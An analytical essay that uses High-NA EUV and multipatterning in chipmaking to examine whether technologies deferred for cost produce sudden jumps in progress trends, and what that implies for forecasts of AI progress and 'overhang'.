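# Technology Deferred for Cost and Forecasts of Sudden Jumps: Evidence from Chipmaking and Its Implications for AI

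## Technology that works but is not yet worth its cost

Deferral for cost means leaving a working technology unused because a cheaper alternative is better value for now. It is common in chipmaking, where a new machine can cost hundreds of millions of dollars and manufacturers test it in the laboratory for years before using it in a factory. It also occurs in artificial intelligence (AI), where researchers have published algorithms and model designs that need more computing power than their results have so far justified. Forecasters who extend past trends have to decide how these unused advances will affect the trend once their cost falls.

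Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips to other firms' designs, owns several of the newest chip-printing machines, known as High-NA EUV, but currently uses them only for research. Each costs an estimated $400 million. TrendForce's *TSMC Rejects High-NA EUV Investment Concerns, Confirms Purchase for R&D Use* (2026) reports that TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, told shareholders in June 2026 that cost alone keeps the machines out of mass production. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) reports that the company's plans through 2029 include no chip generation that needs them. In September, TSMC (2026) said it intends to start using them in mass production in 2030.

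These facts are consistent with two forecasts. Chips may improve abruptly when TSMC switches to the machines, because the technology for a jump already exists in laboratories. Or the chips of 2030 may fall on the same trend line as those of 2029, so that nobody could tell from the trend when the machines were introduced.

### How chipmakers print a chip

Chips are made on wafers, thin discs of silicon that each hold many copies of the same chip. The manufacturer builds transistors (tiny electrical switches) and the wiring between them in dozens of successive layers. For each layer, a machine projects light from a patterned plate called a mask onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. Chemical steps then transfer the pattern into the material underneath.

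Finer patterns need shorter-wavelength light or wider-angle optics. The most advanced factories use extreme-ultraviolet light (EUV) for their finest layers. High-NA EUV uses the same light with wider-angle optics, so one exposure can print details as small as 8 nanometres instead of 13. Standard EUV machines can also reach 8 nanometres by printing the layer in two exposures, which is ostensibly cheaper overall for TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Evidence mounts that TSMC won't adopt next-gen EUV chipmaking tools until 1nm*.

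A node is a generation of manufacturing process. TSMC gives its nodes names such as N2, A14 and A13. The trade press calls A13 a "1.3nm" process, but the number is a label, since a 13-nanometre exposure prints nothing that small. Transistor density, the number of transistors per unit of area, is a better guide to progress. TSMC says that A13 shrinks a chip's area by 6% compared with A14, without using High-NA EUV (Mujtaba, 2026, *TSMC Maps Out A13 “1.3nm” & A12 “1.2nm” Nodes For 2029*).

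Density leaves out price, so chipmakers also watch the cost per transistor:

cost per transistor = cost of a finished wafer ÷ (transistor density × wafer area × yield)

Suppose a new machine raises transistor density by 10% and the cost of a wafer by 15%, while yield, the share of chips on the wafer that work, stays the same. Each transistor then costs about 4.5% more. Although the machine works and the chips are denser, a customer who cares mainly about price has no reason to want them.

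### Four reasons why a known technology goes unused

A known technology may go unused because it costs too much, because it is not yet reliable, because a government forbids it, or because nobody with the means to develop it has taken an interest. A forecaster needs to know which of these obstacles applies, because each disappears in a different way, and some disappear with far more warning than others.

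When cost is the obstacle, the prices of the new and old methods usually converge over years, and firms keep comparing them. Kevin Zhang, a senior vice president at TSMC, said the company needed to find "a right interception point" for High-NA EUV, where the return on investment is highest (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC reiterates it doesn't need High-NA EUV for 1.4nm-class process technology*). Outsiders can attempt the same calculation, but they can still go wrong if a buyer with unusual aims appears. For example, Grace (2020) suggests in *Discontinuous progress in history* that the Paris Gun, the German long-range cannon of the First World War, may have been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth building.

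An unreliable technology needs an engineering solution, and prices can't be used to predict when engineers will find one. They may never find it, or they may find it only after the technology has improved greatly in other ways. Aircraft, for example, were already far faster than ships when they first had the range to cross the Atlantic.

Prohibition delays technology differently than cost does. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) explains that China's production of advanced chips depends on imported equipment that is subject to export controls. If governments lifted those controls, Chinese factories could close a gap of years about as fast as suppliers could deliver the equipment. The timing would depend on politics. The jump would appear in China's trend, but the world's best chips would be no better, since factories elsewhere already use the equipment.

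Neglected technologies leave the most room for surprise, because nobody has been measuring the gap between what is possible and what has been built. The first telegraph cable across the Atlantic carried messages for about a month in 1858, and the next working cable came eight years later, a delay that Grace attributes mostly to a lack of support. How often such neglect occurs is disputed. The research group AI Impacts argues in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* that if extra hardware were a cheap way to get much better AI, it would be odd for developers not to have used it already. This argument is convincing for a field where many well-funded rivals are looking for the same improvements, but less so for the Atlantic cable, where one promoter, Cyrus Field, seems to have led every attempt and kept raising the money.

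In practice, high cost and poor reliability are hard to tell apart, because poor reliability raises the cost per transistor. If a process spoils a third of the chips on a wafer, each good chip costs 50% more. If a machine stands idle half the time, its purchase price is spread over half as many wafers. A manager can therefore truthfully call unreliability a cost problem. Wei mixed the two when he called the obstacle purely one of cost, then said that TSMC would work on efficiency and move the machines into production when conditions were ready.

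One way to check whether a technology works is to see if another company already uses it in products on sale. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Intel began shipping processors with some layers printed on High-NA EUV, at yields matching those of standard EUV machines. ASML makes the machines and Intel competes with TSMC for customers, so both have reasons to emphasize good results, but shipped processors are strong evidence that the technology works. They are little evidence about price. Intel has qualified those layers for both types of machine, so it can use either. Huang (2026), in *High NA EUV chips near production, but economics will be the pacemaker*, counted ten High-NA systems in operation at four customers and judged that adoption now depends less on the optics than on whether chipmakers can justify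 the added cost. Cost therefore seems to have replaced reliability as the main obstacle to using High-NA EUV, at least for a few layers.

### Measuring a discontinuity

"Jump" needs a definition before anyone can test for one. AI Impacts collected historical trends, from ship size to the speed of messages across the Atlantic, and measured each sudden advance in years: how long would the earlier trend have needed to produce the same progress? The calculation, set out in AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, is

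size of discontinuity = (progress since the last data point ÷ past rate of progress) − years elapsed

In AI Impacts' example, the last data point, from five years ago, was 600 units, and progress had been two units a year. A new development reaches 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts classes discontinuities of 10 to 100 years as moderate and those of 100 years or more as large, so this one is at the upper end of moderate.

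Many technologies improve by a percentage each year, and for these the same idea takes a logarithmic form:

years = ln(actual ÷ expected) ÷ ln(1 + growth rate)

The expected value is the last data point carried forward at the old growth rate, and the denominator is one ordinary year of progress on a logarithmic scale. The size of the discontinuity depends on the curve chosen. Treating the 600-unit trend as growth of a third of a percent a year, instead of two units a year, shrinks the discontinuity from 95 years to about 81.

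The growth rate matters far more. According to Grace, the brightest artificial lights improved by around half a percent a year until the 1940s and then by an average of 90% a year for 65 years. A tenfold leap above the expected value would have counted as about 460 years of progress at the earlier rate but less than four years at the later rate, which is too few for AI Impacts to list.

Measuring jumps in years gives awkward results for AI because the underlying trends are very steep. Second Thoughts estimates that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months and that the cost of a given level of AI capability falls tenfold each year. A discovery that cut that cost tenfold overnight would therefore be a discontinuity of one year. To reach the ten-year threshold, AI computing capacity would have to leap to about 145,000 times its expected level. A jump can thus be very important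 to everyone it affects and still fall below the threshold, so for AI it is sensible to give its size as a multiple as well as in years.

AI Impacts' formula subtracts the years that have passed, so catching up to the earlier trend does not count as a discontinuity. If density stood still for eight years while a chipmaker waited for a machine, and then rose by eight years' normal progress in one step, AI Impacts would record no discontinuity, even if the step felt sudden to the chipmaker's customers. First appearances do not count either. The number of processors on sale with High-NA layers went from zero to many in 2026, which is infinitely many years of progress on that measure but unremarkable on any other.

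Whether a technology appears to make a sudden jump can depend on the measure chosen. High-NA EUV improves the finest detail of a single exposure from 13 nanometres to 8 in one step, but the density of the chips on sale and the cost of their transistors may hardly change. AI Impacts likewise found that, across its cases, single features of a product, such as a ship's size, jumped much more often than measures of overall performance. Its researchers also had to judge the earlier trend by eye, and they called only advances that clearly broke with it "robust".

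### Jumps in level and changes of slope

A new technology can also change a trend's growth rate without causing a jump. If a quantity grows by 10% a year, a technology that doubles it overnight and leaves later growth at 10% adds a little over seven years of progress at once. A technology that instead raises growth to 20% a year puts the quantity only 9% above the old trend after one year, and the quantity takes eight years to reach double the old trend. A forecast that misses the jump is wrong by a constant factor from the start, whereas one that misses the change in growth rate has an error that starts small and grows every year.

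Land speed records are a historical example. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) found that the record rose by 1.8 miles per hour a year before jet-propelled cars and by 164 miles per hour a year soon after the first of them. But it also found that no record was more than ten years ahead of a single straight line through all the records.

Such clean separation is unusual. Grace found that the rate of progress changed sharply at least once in 15 of 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15 a sharp change coincided with a discontinuity. She warns that this was a quick observation. The method may also produce part of the overlap. AI Impacts waits until the third data point before it accepts a faster trend as the new normal, so the early points of a steeper slope can register as jumps above the old one. Still, a jump gives forecasters some reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

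### Overhang

Writers on AI often use the word "overhang" for unused potential, but they disagree on what it covers. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* uses it for a situation where there are already enough computers to run many powerful AI systems before anyone has written the software, so the first such system could soon become many. *Taboo “compute overhang”* proposes that the term should mean how far developers could quickly scale up their largest training runs, and advises people to define it whenever they use it. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) uses "capability overhang" to mean the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that people and businesses get from them.

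Here an overhang is a gap between what is possible and what is in use that people could close quickly. Many gaps don't meet this definition. TSMC could not close its gap in a month, because the machines are so large that existing factories need substantial changes to house them. Cost rules out other gaps, since a firm that has deferred a technology for cost would lose money by adopting it today, and the gap tends to stay open until prices change. AI Impacts describes the AI version of this as the opposite of a hardware overhang: the software for powerful AI arrives while the hardware to run it is still expensive, and the first such systems remain rare because few can pay for them.

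## Why a technology adopted at break-even rarely causes a jump

When prices do change, a deferred technology eventually reaches the break-even point, where it first gives as much value per unit of cost as the method already in use. Buyers who care about value for money have no reason to switch earlier, and switching at that point gains them nothing in itself. They gain only afterwards, if the new method keeps improving faster than the old one did.

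The best available value at any moment is the larger of the values offered by the old and new technologies. If both change smoothly, the growth rate of the best available value can change suddenly where they cross, but the value itself cannot jump. This is true even if every buyer switches on the same day, so a rapid change in market share is not evidence of a jump in performance.

### A worked example

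Suppose the old method gives 1 unit of value per dollar today and improves by 10% a year. The new one gives 0.2 units but improves by 40% a year.

| Year | Old method | New method | Best available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 0.39 | 1.21 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.77 | 1.46 |
| 6 | 1.77 | 1.51 | 1.77 |
| 8 | 2.14 | 2.95 | 2.95 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 5.79 | 5.79 |

The methods cross when 1.1^t = 0.2 × 1.4^t, which gives

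t = ln 5 ÷ ln(1.4 ÷ 1.1) ≈ 6.7 years

Both then give about 1.9 units per dollar. After that, the best available value grows by 40% a year instead of 10%, so growth speeds up without a jump.

A jump requires buyers to switch late. If they wait two years past break-even, the value they get goes from 2.3 to 3.7 units per dollar overnight, a factor of about 1.6, or five years of progress at the old rate. In general,

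size of jump in years = years late × (ln(1 + new rate) ÷ ln(1 + old rate) − 1)

The expression in brackets is about 2.5 here, so buyers would have to adopt the new technology four years late to reach AI Impacts' ten-year threshold and about 40 years late to cause a large discontinuity. The expression is much larger when the old trend is slow. If the old method improved by only 1% a year, each year of delay would add about 33 years to the jump, and a four-month delay would reach the ten-year threshold.

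Sparse data can make a switch made at break-even look late. If the last measurement dates from the break-even point and the next comes four years later, AI Impacts' formula gives a discontinuity of about ten years, even though the switch was on time.

### Different buyers, different break-even points

In a real industry, a new method breaks even at different times for different uses, rather than all at once as in the example. A mid-2010s article in the trade journal Semiconductor Engineering describes a cost model, built by Arindam Mallik and colleagues at the Belgian research centre IMEC, that compares EUV with the older printing method layer by layer. The main variable is how many wafers an EUV machine can print per hour.

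EUV matched the older method's cost at 50 to 60 wafers per hour for the lowest wiring layers, about 85 for the transistor gates, and 70 to 90 for the short connections between neighbouring transistors. With the light sources of the time, a machine could print about 50 wafers per hour. Under the model, chipmakers would therefore move a few layers to EUV first and others as the machines became faster. Each move would come near break-even and affect only a small part of the chip's cost. The IMEC group cautioned that its many assumptions could affect the results, but the order in which layers break even matters more here than the exact thresholds.

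Buyers differ, as uses do. The economic historian Paul David notes in *Technology Diffusion, Public Policy, and Industrial Competitiveness* that firms pay different prices for materials, energy, labour and loans, and make different mixes of products. He argues that even if every firm knew everything about a new technology at no cost, adopting it would be profitable for only some of them at any given time.

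Even a major breakthrough can spread slowly, as one did in steelmaking. *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe, 2002) recounts that the basic oxygen furnace dates from 1949, but that the first major American producer did not adopt it until 1964. The furnace accounted for 12.2% of American steel capacity in 1968 and 80% in 1980. However much each steelmaker gained when it switched, the gains reached the national average over more than a decade. Slow adoption smooths only averages, though, and a single adopter could still cause a jump in the record for the country's best steelworks.

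### The value of waiting

Even a well-informed firm often has good reason to wait past break-even, because it can't undo the purchase of a factory or a specialized machine. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives a simple example. A factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever, at no running cost. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with equal probability. The interest rate is 10%.

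A factory built today is worth $1,100 on average, a profit of $300 after its $800 cost. If the firm instead waits a year and builds only if the price rises, it has a one-in-two chance of owning a factory worth $1,650 for $800. That chance is worth $386 today, so waiting is better by $86. Building at once is better only if the factory costs less than $642, well below the $1,100 it is worth.

When value fluctuates continuously, the same reasoning gives a threshold. The firm should invest when the value of the project reaches

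V* = βI ÷ (β − 1)

where I is the cost that the firm can't recover. The number β is always greater than 1 and comes from

β = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √( ((r − δ)/σ² − ½)² + 2r/σ² )

Here r is the interest rate, σ is the volatility of the project's value, and δ is the payout rate, the yearly return the firm gives up by waiting, as a share of the project's value. If r and δ are both 4% and σ is 20%, then β = 2 and V* = 2I, so the firm waits until the project is worth twice its cost. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982), which first worked out the rule, also found that waiting for this ratio of two could be optimal under reasonable assumptions. *A Markup Interpretation of Optimal Rules for Irreversible Investment* (Dixit, Pindyck and Sødal, 1997) describes the choice as a trade-off in which waiting brings a larger net benefit, but later.

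A firm that waits until a machine's savings are worth twice its price usually gets much less than a twofold improvement on the day it adopts. Suppose the price of a new machine, spread over the chips it will make, is 10% of what a chip costs by the old method. At break-even, the machine's savings just cover its price. At V* = 2I, the savings are twice the price, so the full cost of a chip falls by 10% when the firm switches, which is about one year of progress at 10% a year.

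The drop in cost is also limited, because the machine can't save more than the old cost. At V* = 2I, its price can be at most half of the old cost, so the full cost per chip can at most halve. A halving equals 7.3 years of progress at the old rate, which is below AI Impacts' threshold. If σ is 30% instead of 20%, the firm waits until the project is worth 2.8 times its cost, and the largest possible drop equals just over ten years of progress. Pindyck considers volatilities of 20% to 30% conservative for many projects, so a moderate discontinuity could arise this way in principle, but only where nearly all of the cost is the initial purchase.

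### Rivals and expected improvements

Competition gives firms less reason to wait. Pindyck notes that the payout rate δ can represent rivals entering the market, since a firm that waits loses some of the project's value to them. Raising δ from 4% to 8%, with the rest unchanged, lowers the investment threshold from 2 to about 1.4 times cost. Grenadier (2002), in *Option Exercise Games*, modelled several competing firms directly and found that the value of waiting shrinks drastically, so that firms invest very near the break-even point.

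Hoppe describes a model by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole in which two firms watch the cost of a new technology fall, and whichever adopts it first takes business from the other. Each would like to be first at the ideal date. But if one firm plans to wait until then, the other does better by adopting just before, so the first firm plans to adopt even earlier. This continues until being first is worth no more than being second, which happens well before the ideal date.

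Rivalry can also lengthen the delay. If the first adopter shows everyone whether the technology works, each firm would prefer that another go first. Hoppe gives a second case, in which development is expensive and latecomers can enter with a better product. The evidence is mixed. One study she reviews found that American newspapers in the 1960s were less likely to buy offset presses if their only local competitor had closed. Another found little sign that rivals' decisions mattered when British firms bought computer-controlled machine tools. *Timing of Technology Adoption and Product Market Competition* (Milliou and Petrakis, 2009) shows in a theoretical model that tougher competition does not always strengthen the incentive to adopt. Competition probably shortens most delays, but a forecaster can't assume that it shortens every one.

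Buyers also consider whether a better version is coming. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg argued in a 1976 essay, later a chapter called *On technological expectations* (1983), that expectations about future innovation strongly affect when firms adopt a technology, and that these expectations often make sense of delays that look irrational. David points out that policies that speed up innovation can, paradoxically, slow adoption, because the first buyers expect their equipment to become obsolete sooner. Weiss (1994), in *The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption*, tested the idea on printed circuit board makers deciding whether to buy a new assembly technology, and found support for it.

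*Optimal Timing of Technology Adoption* (Farzin, Huisman and Kort, 1998) models a competitive firm that makes an irreversible choice of technology without knowing when a better one will arrive or how much better it will be. In the model, the firm should adopt more slowly than a simple comparison of value and cost would suggest. Farzin and colleagues concluded that a firm able to switch several times should make this extra wait only before its last switch. Hoppe reports that Ulrich Doraszelski later showed that waiting is worthwhile before the earlier switches as well.

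These models provide the best theoretical reason to expect some jumps. Buyers have the most reason to wait when a technology is improving quickly, which is also when each year of waiting adds most to the jump. Competition limits this effect less when a better version is likely to arrive soon. *Strategic Technology Adoptation Taking into Account Future Technological Improvements* models two competing firms that both rush to adopt the current technology if a better one is unlikely to appear soon. As its arrival becomes more likely, one firm and eventually both wait for it.

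The risk of obsolescence can also make firms invest earlier. *Effects of Creative Destruction on the Size and Timing of an Investment* (Balter, Huisman and Kort, 2021) distinguishes two situations. If a better product can make a factory obsolete only after it is built, the firm waits longer to build. If the better product can also destroy the opportunity before the firm has acted, as when the next generation of smartphones is already in development, the firm invests earlier and in a smaller factory. Chipmaking, with its regular succession of nodes, is closer to the second situation, in which purchases are smaller and less delayed. Kuno Huisman works at ASML.

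### When the argument fails

Large, indivisible investments are one way a jump can still occur. A firm that has just built a plant for the old method has already spent much of that method's cost, so it compares the new method's full cost with only the remaining cost of the old one. If half of the old method's cost is already sunk, the firm should keep its plant until the new method is twice as good per dollar. In the worked example, that happens 2.9 years after break-even, and the firm's own trend then jumps by 7.3 years. Such jumps mostly average out in an industry with a hundred plants of different ages, because the owners switch at different times, but not in an industry with one or two plants. David adds that when a technology pays off only at high output, as in petrochemicals, adoption depends on how much a firm expects to sell, and a firm can revise that expectation abruptly.

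A jump is also possible when buyers suddenly become willing to pay much more, as governments do in wartime. Suppose that in year 0 the new method in the worked example performs twice as well as the old one but costs ten times as much, which is why it gives only 0.2 units of value per dollar. Ordinary buyers ignore it for almost seven years, but a buyer who badly needs the performance and can afford the price buys it immediately. The best performance in use then doubles, a jump of 7.3 years. The Paris Gun seems to be an example.

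The same example shows that whether a jump appears depends on the metric. In year 0, the record for peak performance jumps, but value per dollar doesn't, because the expensive machine is poor value. Records for peak performance ignore cost, so the break-even argument doesn't apply to them, and one rich or determined buyer can break them at any time. This probably explains part of AI Impacts' finding that single features of a product jumped more often than overall performance.

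The argument also assumes that the price of the new method follows its cost. A sole supplier can set the price just low enough that buyers switch, and keep the rest of the gain. David notes that suppliers with strong patents may charge higher prices at first, which slows adoption. While the monopoly lasts, buyers see less improvement than the technology makes possible. If a competitor appears and forces the price down to cost, buyers receive the withheld gains all at once. In the worked example, three years of withheld gains would produce a jump of about 7.6 years. Forecasters can often anticipate such a jump, since patents expire on known dates and a rival's product takes time to develop.

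Many deferred options may become affordable at the same time, for instance because they all depend on the same expensive input, but this alone would not cause a jump. An option adds nothing when it has just reached break-even, so a dozen of them add nothing either, although the trend will be steeper afterwards. A jump would occur only if something held them all back past break-even and then stopped doing so. For example, if a dozen independent improvements, each already worth 5%, all came into use in the same year, they would raise value by a factor of 1.8, equal to about six years of growth at the old rate.

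Shleifer's *Implementation Cycles* (1986) describes how deferred technologies could cause a jump. In the model, firms in different industries invent things at different times but hold them back until demand is high. Demand is high when many firms release their inventions, so they all release them together, and the economy moves in booms. This outcome depends on firms expecting one another to wait. *Implementation Cycles in the New Economy*, by Scaramozzino, Vulkan and Temple, extends the model and finds that uncertainty about the growth trend can make delay risky enough that firms bring their innovations forward, at least temporarily, and the cycle disappears. A synchronized release is therefore unlikely in an industry whose customers and competitors are hard to predict.

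### The buffer effect

Deferred options can also make a trend smoother. In the worked example, suppose the old method stops improving in year 4. Its value stays at 1.46 units per dollar while the new method continues to improve, and the two cross in year 5.9 instead of year 6.7. Just before the switch, buyers get 17% less per dollar than the old trend would have given them, but by year 6.7 they are back on it. If the old method instead starts improving by 20% a year from year 4, the crossing is delayed until year 8.2. The deferred method therefore automatically enters sooner when the old method slows down and later when it speeds up.

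Old methods improve faster when a rival threatens them. The Stanford University News Service reported that Rosenberg gave the example of wooden sailing ships, which improved most after newer competitors had appeared. Chipmaking has the same pattern. In *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution*, Adner and Kapoor studied ten transitions between generations of lithography equipment from 1972 to 2009. They found that the pace of replacement depends on the obstacles the new technology still faces and the room that remains to extend the old one, as Tuck School of Business' *In with the New?* explains. Their findings support the mechanism behind the buffer, but they measured the speed of substitution, not how smooth the industry's performance was.

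An industry with several deferred options at different distances from break-even can adopt them one after another over the years. When the usual improvements run short, the next-cheapest option becomes worth using. TSMC's decision to hold High-NA EUV in reserve until 2030 fits this pattern. But if ordinary progress stops and no deferred option is close to break-even, the trend flattens until one gets there.

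A forecaster who extends a smooth trend and then adds the gain from a shelved technology is likely to count that gain twice. The past trend already includes gains from earlier technologies that the industry shelved and later adopted to maintain it, and the next one may only keep the trend going.

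## Multipatterning: how the older method filled the gap

For most of the 2010s, chipmakers relied on multipatterning because EUV was years late. They had expected EUV to replace their older machines, which print with deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light. Instead, they kept those machines and printed their densest layers in several passes rather than one. Transistor density kept rising, but the number of passes also rose, until the extra work cost enough to make EUV worth buying.

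### Why one exposure stopped being enough

The finest pattern that a machine can print in one exposure depends on its light and its optics:

half-pitch = k₁ × wavelength ÷ NA

Pitch is the distance from one line to the next in a row of evenly spaced lines, so the half-pitch is about the width of one line. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect. The factor k₁ covers everything else, such as the angle of the light and the quality of the coating on the wafer. ASML gives 0.25 as the physical lower limit of k₁. Below that, the optics collect too few of the beams that the mask splits the light into to form a pattern of dense lines.

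| Machine | Wavelength | NA | Half-pitch at k₁ = 0.25 | Working or rated half-pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUV immersion | 193 nm | 1.35 | 35.7 nm | about 40 nm |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 10.2 nm | 13 nm |
| High-NA EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 6.1 nm | 8 nm |

Immersion machines hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the NA above 1. According to the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2.0* (ITRS, 2015), a joint industry forecast, a process run at their theoretical limit, a half-pitch of 36 nm, would tolerate almost no error and could not print line ends or bends. The practical limit is therefore about 40 nm, or a pitch of 80 nm. ITRS calls such limits "cliffs" because a chipmaker needs a new machine or a different process to print anything smaller.

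Engineers had already greatly extended the use of single exposures by distorting the shapes on the mask to correct for the blur of printing. According to Abercrombie's *Will EUV Kill Multi-Patterning?*, this stopped working at the 20 nm node because the shapes were so close together that the correction for one overlapped with its neighbour's. Dividing the shapes between two masks gave each one enough room again.

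The industry regarded multipatterning as a stopgap. In its 2011 roadmap, which the Semiconductor Industry Association (2018) later republished, it said that non-optical printing had to enter factories at a half-pitch of 22 nm, and that multipatterning was the likely fallback if EUV was not ready. Neisser and Wurm (2015) recalled in *ITRS lithography roadmap* that they had once thought EUV could be in production by 2014. Instead, chipmakers used multipatterning for the 22 nm node and then the 14 nm node.

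### Printing a layer in several passes

The simplest technique is litho-etch-litho-etch (LELE). The chipmaker assigns alternate lines to two masks, so that each mask has twice the final pitch. The chipmaker prints the first set of lines and etches them into the material below, then coats the wafer again, prints the second set in the gaps and etches those too. Two passes at a pitch of 80 nm can in principle give a pitch of 40 nm.

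LELE's weakness is alignment. If the second exposure lands 3 nm to one side, every gap is 3 nm too wide or too narrow. LELE also helps contact holes, the vertical connections between layers, less than it helps lines. Holes are arranged in two dimensions, so dividing them between two masks increases the distance between neighbours on each mask by a factor of only about 1.4. ITRS found that two masks shrink the pitch of dense holes by about 30% and four masks by about 50%.

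Self-aligned double patterning (SADP) avoids the second exposure. The chipmaker prints temporary lines at a pitch of 80 nm, covers them with a thin film, and etches the film away everywhere except on the lines' vertical sides. Removing the temporary lines leaves two thin walls, called spacers, for each line. The spacers are 40 nm apart and serve as the template for etching the layer underneath. Their position depends mainly on the width of the temporary lines and the thickness of the film, not on the alignment of a second mask.

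Self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP) repeats the spacer process, using the first spacers as the temporary lines for a second set. An 80 nm pitch becomes 40 nm and then 20 nm, a half-pitch of 10 nm. WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2017 + ISSCC 2018* describes how Intel used SAQP to make the fins of its 10 nm transistors (the thin silicon ridges that carry the current), reducing the pitch from 136 nm to 68 nm to 34 nm. This took four more etching and deposition steps than SADP but no extra exposure.

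Small errors in the first lines or in either film leave the final lines unevenly spaced, a fault that Applied Materials' *Advanced Patterning* calls "pitchwalking". The bigger limitation is that spacers produce only long parallel lines. A circuit needs lines that stop and start, so the chipmaker must cut them with further masks, and at small pitches one cut mask is not enough. Scotten Jones, who runs the cost-modelling firm IC Knowledge, estimated in a 2018 talk published by SemiWiki that fins at 5 nm would need four or five cut masks after SAQP, whereas one EUV mask might be enough.

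### What the extra passes cost

Semiconductor Engineering reported that ASML counted 34 lithography steps for the 7 nm node with immersion and multipatterning, but only 9 with EUV. ASML sells both kinds of machine and earns far more on each EUV system, so it had reason to favor EUV, but Jones's independent counts are consistent with ASML's. He put a 7 nm process without EUV at about 85 masks and projected more than 100 for a 5 nm process without it.

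Each added mask also takes time. Jones estimated that a wafer would need about six months to pass through an optical 5 nm process, compared with less than four with EUV. A longer cycle ties up unfinished wafers. It also slows learning, because engineers who change an early step must wait months to see the effect on finished chips.

Each additional lithography step also adds a chance of error. If every step spoiled 0.5% of the chips, 84% would still work after 34 steps and 96% after 9. Real steps vary in difficulty, but TSMC attributes the better yield of N6, a later version of its 7 nm process, partly to its smaller number of masks. Misplaced edges are a particular problem. A line's edge can be in the wrong place because a mask was out of position, a spacer was too thick, or a cut landed slightly off, and the permitted error shrinks with each node.

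### Density kept rising while EUV was late

Multipatterning nevertheless kept transistor density rising. Intel's 14 nm process, which shipped from 2014, had 37.5 million transistors per square millimetre according to Intel's *14 nm technology fact sheet*. TSMC's first 7 nm process, also made without EUV and in production by 2018, had about 102 million by SemiWiki's calculation using the same metric, or 2.7 times the density about four years later. In *Declining density scaling trend for TSMC nodes*, Chen plotted TSMC's nodes from 16 nm onwards and found that density first rose by less than the usual doubling between 7 nm and 5 nm.

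Lammers (2017), in *Innovations at 7nm to keep Moore's Law alive*, noted that cost reductions slowed when double patterning became necessary. But a forecaster who tracked only density would have seen little sign that EUV was missing.

Besides EUV, researchers were developing a stamping method, a way of writing patterns directly with many electron beams, and polymers that arrange themselves into fine lines. Neisser and Wurm reported that all of these, like EUV, had enough resolution for a half-pitch of 10 nm. Quadruple patterning could get close to 10 nm as well, so a new method also had to be cheaper or simpler.

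EUV's break-even point therefore depended on how many immersion passes one EUV exposure could replace. Ignoring differences in yield, EUV is cheaper for a layer when

number of immersion passes × cost of one immersion pass > cost of one EUV pass

Mark Phillips, then a director of lithography at Intel, told Semiconductor Engineering that one EUV mask had to replace at least three immersion masks, and the process steps that go with them, to be worth its cost. Slides that EUV Litho published in 2017 also give three to one as the industry's target. The table, based mainly on Semiconductor Engineering's *Single Vs. Multi-Patterning EUV*, shows how the number of immersion exposures needed for the densest wiring layers grew towards that threshold and then past it.

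| Node | Immersion exposures per layer |
|---|---|
| 28 nm | 1 |
| 20 nm | 2 |
| 7 nm | 3 |
| 5 nm | 6 to 8 (projected) |

The projection for 5 nm came from Michael Lercel of ASML, who called that many exposures "not at all workable".

Jones's cost model gave about the same break-even point. He compared a 7 nm process that used 83 optical masks with a version that used 68 optical masks and 5 EUV masks. Each EUV exposure thus replaced three optical ones on average, and the two wafers cost about the same. The EUV version needed less factory space and less time. But Jones assumed that EUV machines would run 90% of the time, and Intel had just reported about 75%, so EUV had not quite reached cost parity when he presented his figures.

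Not everyone agrees that EUV was clearly cheaper, even in later years. In another SemiWiki article, based on cost estimates from 2021, two immersion passes cost much less than one EUV exposure, and four cost less than two EUV exposures. A Chinese foundry's production of 7 nm-class chips with DUV alone prompted the article. The comparison covers the cost of patterning and leaves out EUV's faster production and fewer misplaced edges. It is still a good reason to treat the threshold of three as a rule of thumb that varies by layer.

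In 2015, ITRS projected that quadruple patterning would be enough for wiring until at least 2018, and perhaps 2022, but that contact holes would need more than four passes as early as 2019. It concluded that contact holes would probably be the first reason for chipmakers to adopt an alternative.

### The saving forecast in 2013

The IMEC group whose layer-by-layer thresholds appear in the previous section had expected EUV to pay off much sooner. In *The need for EUV lithography at advanced technology for sustainable wafer cost*, Mallik, Vansumere and colleagues (2013) modelled the cost of a finished wafer at successive nodes. In their model, the cost rose 30% from 28 nm to 20 nm and a further 70% from 20 nm to 14 nm if chipmakers stayed with immersion and multipatterning. They predicted that a 14 nm wafer would cost 30% less with EUV.

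These are costs per wafer. If density doubles at each node and yield stays the same, the cost per transistor falls by 35% at 20 nm but by only 15% at 14 nm with multipatterning. With EUV, the cost per transistor at 14 nm falls by about 40%, if the 30% saving is a share of the 14 nm wafer's cost. So even in the model, EUV mostly restored the usual rate of progress. A one-off 30% saving equals about one year of progress for an industry that halves its cost per transistor every two years.

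Chipmakers did not get that saving at 14 nm because they had no EUV machines fit for mass production when the node began shipping in 2014, and they chose multipatterning again for 10 nm. Mallik and colleagues had acknowledged in 2013 that immersion had displaced EUV from the upcoming 14 nm node, so their figure described what EUV could save once it was ready. In *The economic impact of EUV lithography on critical process modules* (Mallik, Horiguchi and colleagues, 2014), the IMEC group examined when EUV would become economical and how that depended on the speed of the machines.

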